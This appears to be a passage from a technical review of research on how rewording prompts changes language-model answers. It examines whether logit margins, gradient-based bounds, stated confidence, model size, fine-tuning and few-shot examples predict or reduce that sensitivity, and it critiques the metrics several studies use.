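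They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Images of the same class moved closer together over the first three of its four stages. They conclude that rewording has such a large effect because language models, unlike image classifiers, spread equivalent inputs apart.

Much of that growth in distance could have other causes. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is impossible on that scale, so they evidently did not scale the language models' vectors in the same way. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, report that hidden states commonly become longer by orders of magnitude as they pass through a language model. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees are 1 apart. If both grow to length 70 at the same angle, they are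 70 apart, although only their lengths have changed.

A starting distance near 0 is also unsurprising when two templates end with the same word. A model predicts the next token from the state at the last position of the prompt, and that position starts from the same list of numbers in both templates. The states can differ only as later layers bring in information from the rest of the prompt, so some growth in distance is unavoidable in any model that uses the whole prompt. It would be more informative to compare the distance between two wordings of one question with the distance between two different questions in the same wording.

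For a given pair of prompts, the difference in the final log-probability is the same whichever layer the analysis starts from. A limit that rises from layer to layer therefore means that the estimate allows a wider range in the later layers, or that the estimates from the early layers are too low, not that the model becomes more sensitive.

Liu and Chu also divided the variation in the next-token logit between the template and the question. In nine of the eleven models, the template accounted for more of it. But a shift in the logits can change the answer only if it favours one option over another, and a template that requires a letter as the answer may raise the logits of all the letters equally, which leaves the margin unchanged.

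### Whether a straight line is good enough

A first-order Taylor expansion is accurate for small steps, and its error grows with the square of the distance. Liu and Chu assume that equivalent prompts lie close together, but report that the model moves them far apart. They acknowledge that a first-order approximation may introduce errors for such a complex function, and plan to add higher-order terms.

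The error can be large even in the simplest case, with two options and only the margin varying. At a margin of 3, the model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, and the curve of log-probability against margin is nearly flat. A straight line from that point predicts that if the margin falls by 4, the log-probability will fall by 0.19. But at the new margin of −1, the probability is 27%, so the log-probability has actually fallen by 1.26. The model now favors the wrong answer, and the fall is more than six times the supposed upper limit. The inequality limits only the straight-line estimate, so the actual fall can exceed it.

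Experiments suggest that real models can behave like this. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in small steps, recording the output at each step. Between prompts with unrelated continuations, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. A gradient measured in the flat part would barely indicate the coming jump. The jumps were sharper in larger models, although the largest had only seven billion parameters.

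Janiak and colleagues also found that similar prompts, such as two sentences that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", seemed to lie in the same flat region. This is in some tension with the claim that models spread equivalent prompts apart, although two prompts can be far apart and still lie in one region where the output hardly varies.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* tests the straight-line method directly, using the margin instead of the log-probability. The paper measures how the margin of Qwen3-32B responded to small changes in a state halfway through the model, and uses this to estimate how much of the margin each rewrite would remove. It scores the estimate by AUROC, the probability that a rewrite that caused an error ranks as riskier than one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The estimate scored 0.68, while the margin on the original prompt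 alone scored 0.87. The estimated reduction almost never exceeded the margin, even for rewrites that did change the answer. The result concerns one layer and one position in the prompt, so it does not rule out every method based on gradients.

### The link with PSS and the steering test

Liu and Chu offer two pieces of evidence that their limit is related to actual sensitivity. One is that it correlates with PSS within each family of models, but each family had only two or three members. The comparison also uses averages, so it does not show that the questions with the highest limits are the ones whose answers change.

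Confidence may explain part of this correlation. With two options, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the margin multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. That factor is 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.4 when p is 60%. A low limit can therefore reflect high confidence, even if rewording moves the hidden states just as far. To separate the effects of confidence and distance, a researcher would have to compare questions with the same confidence whose hidden states move different distances when reworded.

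The other piece of evidence is an experiment known as activation steering. Liu and Chu ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. They then compared the result with an ordinary run on the second prompt. These are the average differences for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge:

| Where they replaced the state | Difference in log-probability of the right answer | Equivalent ratio of probabilities |
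|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

In the first row, the probability of the right answer typically differed by a factor of about 12 between two equivalent prompts. Some of that difference probably reflects whether the template led the model to begin its answer with a letter at all, so the factor overstates the shift in the margin.

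The difference shrank in every combination of model and dataset, and it shrank more when the replacement was made in a deeper layer. Liu and Chu take this as proof that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity. The test does show that the replaced state carries much of the effect of the wording. But replacing the final state would remove the whole difference in any model of this kind, because the model computes its logits from that state. We would therefore expect larger reductions in deeper layers whether or not the theory is right. The replacement also removes the distance and the direction together, so it cannot show which matters.

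Similar experiments that count repaired answers give less uniform results. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), replacing hidden states repaired 72% of the changed answers in Llama-3-8B, 5% in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. In some models, the effect of a rewording seems to be spread over so many parts that no single replacement can undo it. Repairing an answer is also harder than reducing a difference in log-probability, because the right option must become the most probable again.

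### Confident answers that change

The claim that sensitivity reflects low confidence is hardest to defend when a model confidently gives one answer, then confidently gives a different one under a new prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected factual questions that a model answered correctly every time, with both greedy decoding and random sampling, and then placed the same questions in new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student named Bob answers questions in a test that he only needs to pass, and the text contains small deliberate mistakes.

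Some answers became wrong, and the models gave many of the wrong answers with high certainty. For each model, Simhi and colleagues set the certainty threshold that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. In the child setting, Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its errors.

Such a case needs a very large shift in the margin. With two options, going from 90% confidence in the right answer to 90% confidence in the wrong one changes the margin by 4.4. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, a Llama model's confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random selections of its errors, so these events were not just random noise.

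The figures are shares of the errors, not of all answers, so they do not show that confident answers change often. The story about Bob might also suggest to a model that mistakes are acceptable, which would make it more than a rewording. That objection applies less to the child setting. Still, these cases show that changing the setting can produce shifts much larger than a comfortable margin.

### Confident answers that are wrong

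The margin argument applies even when the leading option is wrong. If a model gives a wrong option 99% probability, rewording will rarely change its answer. S is then 0, so the question would count as robust and high-confidence in the ProSA experiment. It would strengthen the correlation that Zhuo and colleagues found, even though the model's answer is wrong.

Stable mistakes are common, including in fairly recent models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four financial datasets, with ten kinds of changes such as paraphrases, translations and reordered options. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% came from cases with a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version. For paraphrases alone, the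 share with identical wrong answers was 69%.

Consistency was still informative, since the counts imply an error rate of about 6% among the consistent cases and 34% among the inconsistent ones. But nearly nine tenths of all cases were consistent, so they accounted for most of the mistakes despite their low error rate. Weaker models can be consistently wrong much more often. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical questions.

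Both studies measured whether answers stayed the same, not how probable the model considered them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) collected errors that models had made with high confidence and drew ten new answers to each question. In models further trained to be helpful assistants, 68% of these errors were rigid, meaning that the same invented name or fact recurred in the new answers. This shows that a false answer with high probability can be as stable as a true one. However, the prompt stayed the same, so the result is evidence about chance variation, not rewording.

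## How well confidence predicts robustness in tests

An open model provides a probability for its answer to a question. If that probability predicted which answers would stay the same when the question was reworded, much less testing would be needed. ProSA cannot settle whether it does, because Zhuo and colleagues measured confidence and sensitivity on the same prompts. Two studies from 2026 compare confidence on one prompt with the answers to other prompts, but they report the relationship in different ways.

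One uses AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings of the same items are identical and −1 when they are opposite.

### Margins on multiple-choice questions

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026) reports the larger test. The researchers took 500 MMLU questions and six published rewrites of each, some with added distracting details and some with sentences recast in forms such as "It was ... that". Qwen3-32B got 399 of the original questions right, then failed on 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions, or 8%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got 428 right and failed on 185 of the 2,568 rewrites, or 7%. Neither model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers measured the margin in logits on the original prompt.

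The margin predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen and 0.787 for Gemma. If the risk scores of failures and successes are normally distributed with the same spread, Qwen's AUROC roughly means that a tester who flagged the riskiest tenth of the rewrites would catch about half of the failures. About four in ten flagged rewrites would fail. This is accurate enough to decide where to test further, but not to replace that testing.

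The margin also has only one value per question, so it cannot predict which rewordings the model will answer incorrectly. Qwen failed at least one rewrite of 93 questions, but it answered other rewrites correctly for 92 of them. The researchers measured how far each rewrite moved the model's hidden state and how much that distance grew between two later layers, then compared failed and successful rewrites of the same question. A combination of the two measurements identified the failed rewrite in 81% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The difficulty of the original question cannot explain this result, because it is the same for both rewrites in a pair.

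This fits the argument that robustness depends on the size of the shift as well as the margin. Combining the margin with the measured distance halfway through the model and its growth from there to the end raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.907. Using layers 52 and 54 of 64 raised it to 0.953, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those layers for their good results on the same questions.

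However, these measurements require running the reworded prompt through most of the model, and by then finishing the run and reading the answer takes little more work. They help explain failures afterward, but the margin is the only one of these predictors available from the original prompt alone.

The margin also did well on ReClor, a set of logical reading questions. Qwen failed on 15 of 604 rewrites that had passed an AI check of their meaning. The margin alone reached 0.956, while the three-part score fitted on MMLU reached 0.926. With so few failures, the standard error of each figure is roughly 0.04, so the margin's lead could be due to chance. The three-part score ranked the risks well but overestimated them, predicting an average failure rate of 10% when the actual rate was 2.5%.

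Some of the MMLU rewrites may have changed the task. An AI-assisted check of 600 rewrites rejected every example from three of the six rewrite types. The three-part score did about as well on the accepted rewrites as on the rejected ones, but the accepted group contained only 19 failures. The comparison also did not test the margin by itself.

### A weaker result on medical records

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, January 2026) reported a much weaker link. The researchers gave MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, instructions that clinicians had written about patients' records. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the record supported each instruction. For each case, the researchers compared the margin under a base prompt, this time measured in probability, with the flip rate over three paraphrases of that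 prompt.

Cases that never flipped mostly had margins close to 1, and the typical margin fell as the flip rate rose. But the rank correlation between margin and stability was only 0.204, with a p-value of 0.056, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Those two figures imply a sample of only about 88 cases, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.40.

A prompt's accuracy did not reliably predict its stability either. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried different base prompts with Llama 3 70B on the same task, prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. They also built an optimizer that rewrites prompts to improve both accuracy and stability. It lowered flip rates in eight of nine combinations of model and task, but accuracy often fell somewhat.

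### Why the two results differ

An AUROC of 0.869 and a rank correlation of 0.204 are closer than they look. If a share q of the rewrites fail, and each rewrite counts as one item, then

rank correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3q(1 − q))

When failures are rare, nearly all items tie as successes, so even a perfect predictor cannot reach a high rank correlation. The table shows the formula applied to the margin results from *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*.

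| Test | Rewrites that failed | AUROC | Equivalent rank correlation | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 8.1% | 0.869 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU | 7.2% | 0.787 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReClor | 2.5% | 0.956 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The best AUROC in the table corresponds to the lowest rank correlation. All three correlations fall within the plausible range for the clinical study. The comparison is inexact because Kolbeinsson and colleagues averaged over three paraphrases of each case, and averaging tends to raise a correlation. The conversion narrows the gap between the studies but may not close it.

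Testing with few paraphrases also weakens any measured correlation between confidence and robustness, because many fragile cases look stable. With three paraphrases, the flip rate for a case can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. If 10% of all possible wordings flip a case, 73% of such tests will show no flips.

The kind of rewording may matter more. In the MMLU test, each question had its own rewrites, whereas all the cases in the clinical test shared the same three paraphrases of the instruction. If one of these paraphrases pushed every answer towards "yes", a low-margin "no" would flip, but an equally low-margin "yes" would not. Half of the low-margin cases would then look stable, even though the margin correctly showed that a small push towards "no" would flip them.

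The tests also counted different outcomes. The MMLU test started from right answers and counted only changes to wrong ones, while the clinical test counted any change of answer, whether or not the original was right. The models and tasks were very different too, and two studies are too few to separate these influences. The unit of the margin is not the cause, because margins in probability and in logits rank the cases in the same order on a yes-or-no question.

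### What the margin may be standing in for

Even a strong link between margin and robustness would not show that confidence itself explains robustness, because something else could account for the link. *Exact on Paper* (2026) examined a different kind of disturbance, in which shortcuts in the software that runs a model change its graded answers while the prompt stays the same. A low margin along the written output predicted which answers changed, with an AUROC of 0.89, and the 10% of items with the lowest margins contained 70% of the changes. But output length alone reached an AUROC of 0.88. Long outputs contain more points at which two tokens nearly tie, so a tester could have found most of the fragile answers from length alone.

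The same study supports the idea that larger shifts overcome larger margins. Storing the model's numbers in a coarser 8-bit format also changed answers with moderate margins, and the AUROC of the margin fell to 0.78.

Difficulty is a likely explanation for the MMLU result, but length is not, because the models answered with a single letter. Among the 378 questions that both Qwen and Gemma answered correctly in their original form, the two models tended to be fragile on the same ones, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Something about those questions or their rewrites must make different models fragile on them. The questions could be hard, or the rewrites could be poor.

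In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions by giving each a difficulty between 0 and 1 and generating right and wrong answers accordingly. A confidence score based only on the difficulty, with no information about the answer, still predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.83 and was almost perfectly calibrated. The simulation concerns correctness, but a margin that merely reflected difficulty could predict robustness in the same way.

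### Attempts to predict stability by other means

If the margin is unavailable, a tester might try to spot a risky wording from its text. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for testing this, named PromptSET. It contains 11,469 questions, each with nine variations, from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The task is to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral-Nemo will answer a given wording correctly.

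On the TriviaQA part, the best methods were classifiers trained on the text of the prompts, and about 66% of their predictions were right. The published results imply that the models answered just under half of the prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 52% to 55% of the time. Asking the models whether they could answer a prompt worked no better than chance, and Llama answered yes for nearly every prompt.

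Scores were higher on HotpotQA, where the best method reached 71%, but always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time because the models answered only about 11% of the prompts correctly.

PromptSET does not directly test which answers stay the same when a question is reworded. A classifier could do fairly well by identifying hard questions, even if it could not predict which wordings of a question would lead to wrong answers. Some variations also change the question. One original asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and its variation asks for the "geographical location". The answer key lists Khartoum for both, although an answer that names no city would be reasonable for the second. None of the methods used the models' token probabilities, so their poor results are not evidence that the margin is a poor predictor.

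Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, start from the model's final hidden state instead. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far this state can move before the probabilities of the next token change by more than a set amount. Let o_i be the probability of token i, w_i the list of numbers that the model uses to compute that token's logit, and μ the average of these lists, weighted by probability. For a permitted change of ε, the bound is

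δ = ε / √( Σ o_i² × |w_i − μ|² )

A large δ means the probabilities are stable. When one token has nearly all the probability, μ is close to that token's list and the other tokens have almost no weight, so δ is large.

However, δ can also be large when the model is very uncertain about the next token. Suppose the lists for different tokens are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and ε is 1. Then δ is 10.5 if two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, and 10.1 if 100 tokens have 1% each. In the second case, no single probability can change much in absolute terms, but the slightest change can make a different token the most likely.

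In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found that δ rose with the logit margin on prompts chosen to produce high confidence, with a correlation of 0.62. On a more varied set of prompts, the correlation was −0.40, and δ mostly reflected how evenly the model spread its probability over many tokens. δ measures how stable the whole set of probabilities is, not whether the top answer will stay the same.

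Liu and colleagues also used δ to choose better prompts. On MMLU questions that were ambiguous to the model, these prompts reduced the performance drop under small changes from 30% to 10%. But they also raised accuracy from 40% to 70% and the average logit margin from 1.5 to 4.0, so it is unclear how much δ itself contributed.

A stable answer may also be wrong. On one GSM8K problem, adding the words "7 days" to the question reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, even though the original answer had a margin of 3.25 logits. δ rose from 8 to 47, so the wrong answer was much more stable than the fairly fragile right one. With a different instruction and no solved examples, accuracy was still 0% and δ was over 49,000.

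### Confidence changes with the wording

A margin measured on one prompt is also less useful if rewording the prompt would change it considerably. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to the options of a multiple-choice question across paraphrases. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except an untuned Qwen model, where it was above 0.7. Each correlation covers only a handful of options, so individual values are noisy, but averages this low suggest that the preferences of most of these models depended heavily on the wording.

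Standard calibration checks can miss such changes because they average over many questions. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the researchers removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typos, altering 5% to 10% of the words at the higher setting. The average gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed, rising from 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and from 16.4 to 16.6 for Gemma-3-27B. Yet individual answers changed. On one arithmetic question, Qwen3-14B still chose the right option after the researchers removed some accents, but switched to a wrong one after another edit of the same kind.

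Xia and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. They tested ten ways to estimate confidence on 11 models, using ten versions of an instruction such as "answer the question". On the two datasets with full results in the paper's main text, the estimates for a given question had an average standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.11 across the versions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This steadiness is less reassuring than it sounds because Xia and colleagues compared only prompts that had led to answers with the same meaning, which leaves out the cases where rewording changed the answer. They also kept the question itself fixed. And a method can be steady because it responds to very little. One of the ten methods uses only the question, so under a given prompt it gives the same confidence to every answer, right or wrong. The main failing Xia and colleagues found was that most methods gave similar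 confidence to answers with different meanings.

One way to improve uncertainty estimates is to ask each question in several wordings. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 questions from TriviaQA and estimated its uncertainty from how much six answers to each question differed. The estimate predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.79 when all six answers came from one wording, and 0.85 when each came from a different paraphrase. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature also improved the prediction, but it made the answers less accurate.

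Cox and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, not whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

They also split the variation in the answers into two parts. They converted each answer into a point in space, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and then used the rule

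total variance = variance between paraphrases + average variance within a paraphrase

When Llama 2-Chat answered two paraphrases of each TriviaQA question six times each, differences between the paraphrases accounted for 38% of the variance. The estimated share if wording had no effect is about 17%. For the base model, before training on human feedback, the measured share was 34%.

Spreading 12 answers over six paraphrases raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat version but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model generalises well across wordings and that later training may undo this. But the base model's 34% is still twice the expected share, so wording had a considerable effect on it. All three models tested are now old.

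This method uses agreement across paraphrases to judge whether an answer is right, instead of using confidence to predict that agreement. It is a good way to get a more trustworthy estimate of confidence, but it doesn't save work in predicting robustness, because the tester has already done the rewording that a confidence score was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Stated confidence and written reasoning

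Many commercial models return an answer without its probability. This was true of the models Kolbeinsson and colleagues used through a cloud service, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could measure how often those models changed their answers but not whether the margin predicted the changes.

Asking a model how confident it is may be a poor substitute for measuring its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two for 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and across single questions, the average correlation between these ratings and the token probabilities was only 0.135.

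This is hard to see in averages. The correlation was 0.48 when each point was the mean for one combination of task, model and prompt, but a model that rates its confidence higher on an easy task than on a hard one may still give nearly the same rating to every question within a task. Models trained to follow instructions often gave most questions ratings near the top of the scale and probabilities near 1.

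Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the models' stated confidence but weakened its link with the token probabilities. Telling the models to base their ratings on their internal probabilities made no significant difference. The ratings were still useful for combining 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-nano, where giving more weight to higher-rated answers produced 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for a simple majority vote. None of this tests whether stated confidence predicts robustness, but the ratings are too loosely related to the token probabilities to substitute for the margin.

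When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of its answer letter shows how well the letter fits that reasoning, not how likely the model was to reach that answer. For example, once a model has written "so the polysaccharides must be correct", the letter D is almost certain to follow. A different wording of the question could lead the model to reason differently and answer B with the same confidence.

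*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme version of this effect in models that answer questions about images. When a model reasoned and answered again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in view, the probability of its answer rose to nearly 100% after a single round. In ordinary use, reasoning that mentioned the final answer more often tended to make that answer more probable, even when it was wrong. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) also reports that reasoning before answering makes models more confident, especially when they are wrong.

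Stated confidence may rise for a similar reason. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that if a model settles on an answer at the start and then writes text that supports it, longer reasoning will raise its stated confidence without making it more likely to be right. The argument assumes that the model never changes its answer. Real models sometimes correct themselves, so confidence can mislead in this way but doesn't always.

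For a model that reasons, a better measure of confidence would be how often it reaches the same answer when run repeatedly on the original prompt. But that takes many runs, which a tester could use to try paraphrases instead.

### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would record the margin on one prompt per question, then collect answers to paraphrases not used to measure it. People would have to check that the paraphrases kept the question's meaning. Each question would need about a dozen paraphrases, because three are too few to tell a fairly stable answer from a very stable one. The tester would also have to run each prompt several times to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the wording.

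Holding difficulty fixed is the hardest part. The tester could sort the questions into bands by how often people or several other models answer the original wording correctly, then calculate the AUROC of the margin within each band. With five bands and a failure rate of 8%, collecting 200 failures in each band would take about 12,500 rewrites, or roughly 1,000 questions with 12 paraphrases each.

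Initially right and initially wrong answers would need separate results, since a stable wrong answer is not a success. If the AUROC stayed near 0.87 within the bands, the margin would help predict robustness beyond what question difficulty explains. If the AUROC fell close to 0.5, the margin would mostly measure difficulty, and the claim that low confidence explains prompt sensitivity would lose much of its support.

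## Whether larger models and few-shot examples reduce sensitivity

A developer who can't tell which answers are sensitive to rewording can still try to make all of them less so. Two common ways are to use a larger model and to put solved examples in the prompt. The evidence that examples help is fairly consistent, but studies disagree about whether larger size does, sometimes for the same models.

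### Early results on size

The results in Zhuo and colleagues' 2024 paper only partly support the statement in its abstract that larger models are more robust. Llama3-70B-Instruct had the lowest average PSS over four benchmarks, but two of the smallest models, InternLM2-7B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct, also had low averages. The Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters had similar averages.

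Accuracy accounts for part of Llama3-70B's lead. On HumanEval, its kappa, which corrects for accuracy, was only slightly higher than that of Llama3-8B.

Chatterjee and colleagues concluded in the same year that more parameters do not necessarily reduce sensitivity. Measured with their POSIX index on MMLU, the 7B model in the open OLMo family was about twice as sensitive as the 1B model. This held for typos, templates and paraphrases.

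Their results for Llama-2 give more support to the idea that larger models are less sensitive. They compared the 7B and 13B models, in both base and chat versions, on MMLU and on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. Counting typos, templates and paraphrases separately gives twelve comparisons, and the 13B model was less sensitive in ten of them. Both exceptions were for template changes on MMLU.

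Sadrieh cites a less favourable result from Cao and colleagues (2024). The standard deviation of scores across prompts rose from 0.133 for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 0.156 for the 70B version, although the larger model had a higher average score. The 70B model's scores on its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points.

### Splitting a score into the effects of words

A much larger study, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 50 open models from six families. It measured how a template changes the influence of particular words in the question, even when the answer stays the same.

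The method starts with a score for the correct answer. If p is the probability of the token that states it, the score is

v = ln(p / (1 − p))

The researchers then replace words in the question and options with a mask token, which hides them from the model, and leave the template intact. They calculate v for every possible combination of hidden words, so a question with n words needs 2^n runs, or 32,768 for 15 words.

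From these scores they work out how much each combination of words contributes beyond its parts. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is −2.0 when both words are hidden, −1.5 with only "green" visible, −1.8 with only "hand" visible and 1.0 with both. Alone, "green" adds 0.5 and "hand" adds 0.2. The pair adds a further

1.0 − (−1.5) − (−1.8) + (−2.0) = 2.3

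because the idiom exists only when both words are present. For any set of words S, the general formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′)

where the sum runs over all subsets S′ of S, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ are visible. Adding the effects of all visible combinations to the score of the fully masked question gives back the model's score exactly.

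That exact match follows from algebra and would hold for any function of the words, so it isn't evidence that the model uses these combinations. Better evidence is that the largest 3% to 5% of the effects closely reproduce the scores. The full method also includes effects that occur when any one of several words is present, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a bad review. It divides the score between the two types of effect so that as few effects as possible are large.

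### The IPS metric

Qin and colleagues compare the large effects, which they call salient, under two templates. They first rescale the effects for each prompt so that the largest has size 1, and count an effect as salient if its size is above 0.1. If a combination has effect a under one template and b under the other, its relative change is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) averages the relative change in effect over all combinations that are salient under at least one of the two templates, then over all pairs of templates and all questions. The relative change is 0 if the effect stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles and 2 if it reverses sign.

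The main test used ARC and MMLU questions in five templates that differed only in capital letters, colons and the punctuation after option letters. IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the steadiest model, to 1.75 for the base version of Mistral-7B. Even 1.27 is a high average, because an effect that keeps its sign must grow or shrink about 4.5-fold to have a relative change that large.

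In one of their examples, the question is which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's choice from dogs to chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

When the answer changed between templates, about half of the salient effects reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient effects were unstable, including 60% to 80% of them in the individual cases the researchers examined.

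These effects can change greatly without changing the answer, because different effects can add up to the same score. For example, effects of 3 and −1 add up to 2, and so do two effects of 1. Still, models with lower IPS tended to give the same answer more often across templates, which suggests that the metric captures something relevant. The metric would be more useful if unstable effects under two templates could predict a changed answer under a third.

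### Four factors that lowered IPS

Qin and colleagues report that four things reduce sensitivity: larger model size, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example instructions and responses), a dense architecture and few-shot examples. The table shows IPS by size for five series of models.

| Series | 0.5B to 1B | 7B to 8B | 13B to 14B | 32B | 70B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
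| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.41 | not tested |
| Llama-2, chat | not tested | 1.69 | 1.54 | not tested | 1.43 |
| OLMo-2, instruction-tuned | 1.74 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.62 | not tested |
| OLMo, base | 1.63 | 1.70 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Larger models were clearly less sensitive in the Qwen and Llama-2 series. In OLMo-2, nearly all the improvement came between 1B and 7B, and in the original OLMo the smaller model was less sensitive. Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity more consistently than size did, with the fine-tuned model having a lower IPS than its base version in 14 of 15 pairs.

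A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token, which saves computation. Qin and colleagues suggest that a change in the template may send the same question to different experts. They compared four pairs of models with a similar number of parameters in use per token. In every pair, the mixture-of-experts model had the higher IPS on both benchmarks.

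The pairs were not perfectly matched. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token and had an IPS of 1.58 on ARC, compared with 1.48 for the dense Qwen3-4B, which uses 4 billion. Judging by the trend among the small dense Qwen3 models, going from 3 to 4 billion would lower IPS by about 0.05, so the difference in parameters used per token could explain about half the gap. Two of the other pairs compared models from different generations or projects.

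All four factors mainly stabilized low-order effects, which involve at most a third of the words. Effects involving more than two thirds of the words were the least stable to begin with and improved little. Qin and colleagues infer that models learn stable simple patterns more easily than stable complex ones.

Part of that contrast may come from how the effects are calculated. The effect of k words combines 2^k scores, so small changes in the scores add up. If a new template shifts each score independently by a typical amount s, the effect of two words shifts by about 2s and the effect of ten words by about 32s. Effects of many words would then look unstable even if the model had no special difficulty with complex patterns.

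### Why the studies disagree

Some models appear in both the POSIX and the IPS results, so the two can be compared directly. In the table, POSIX measures sensitivity to template changes on MMLU, and IPS measures it on ARC. A fall means lower sensitivity.

| Comparison | POSIX | IPS |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo base, 1B to 7B | 0.90 to 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.70 |
| Llama-2 base, 7B to 13B | 1.12 to 1.16 | 1.72 to 1.63 |
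| Llama-2 chat, 7B to 13B | 0.81 to 0.86 | 1.69 to 1.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, base to chat | 1.12 to 0.81 | 1.72 to 1.69 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | 1.11 to 1.05 | 1.66 to 1.47 |
| OLMo-7B, base to instruct | 1.67 to 1.50 | 1.70 to 1.59 |
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 1.22 to 1.46 | 1.75 to 1.63 |

The two metrics agree on the direction in four of the seven rows. Both show the odd result that OLMo became more sensitive with size, so that result seems to come from the model and not from the choice of metric. The metrics disagree on both size comparisons for Llama-2, where POSIX barely changed, and on Mistral, where the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

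One reason for disagreement is that POSIX depends on how sharply a model concentrates its probability. Suppose a rewording moves the margin between two options from 0.5 to −0.5 logits. The answer changes, and the POSIX value for the question is 0.5. If all the model's logits were three times as large, the margin would go from 1.5 to −1.5 and the value would be 1.5. PSS would stay the same because the answers would be the same, and so would IPS because it measures relative changes.

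A model that gives all the options nearly equal probabilities can also get a very low POSIX value. If it gives A 26% and B 25% under one wording and the reverse under another, its answer changes but the value is only 0.04. This might help explain OLMo-1B's low POSIX scores, though not its low IPS.

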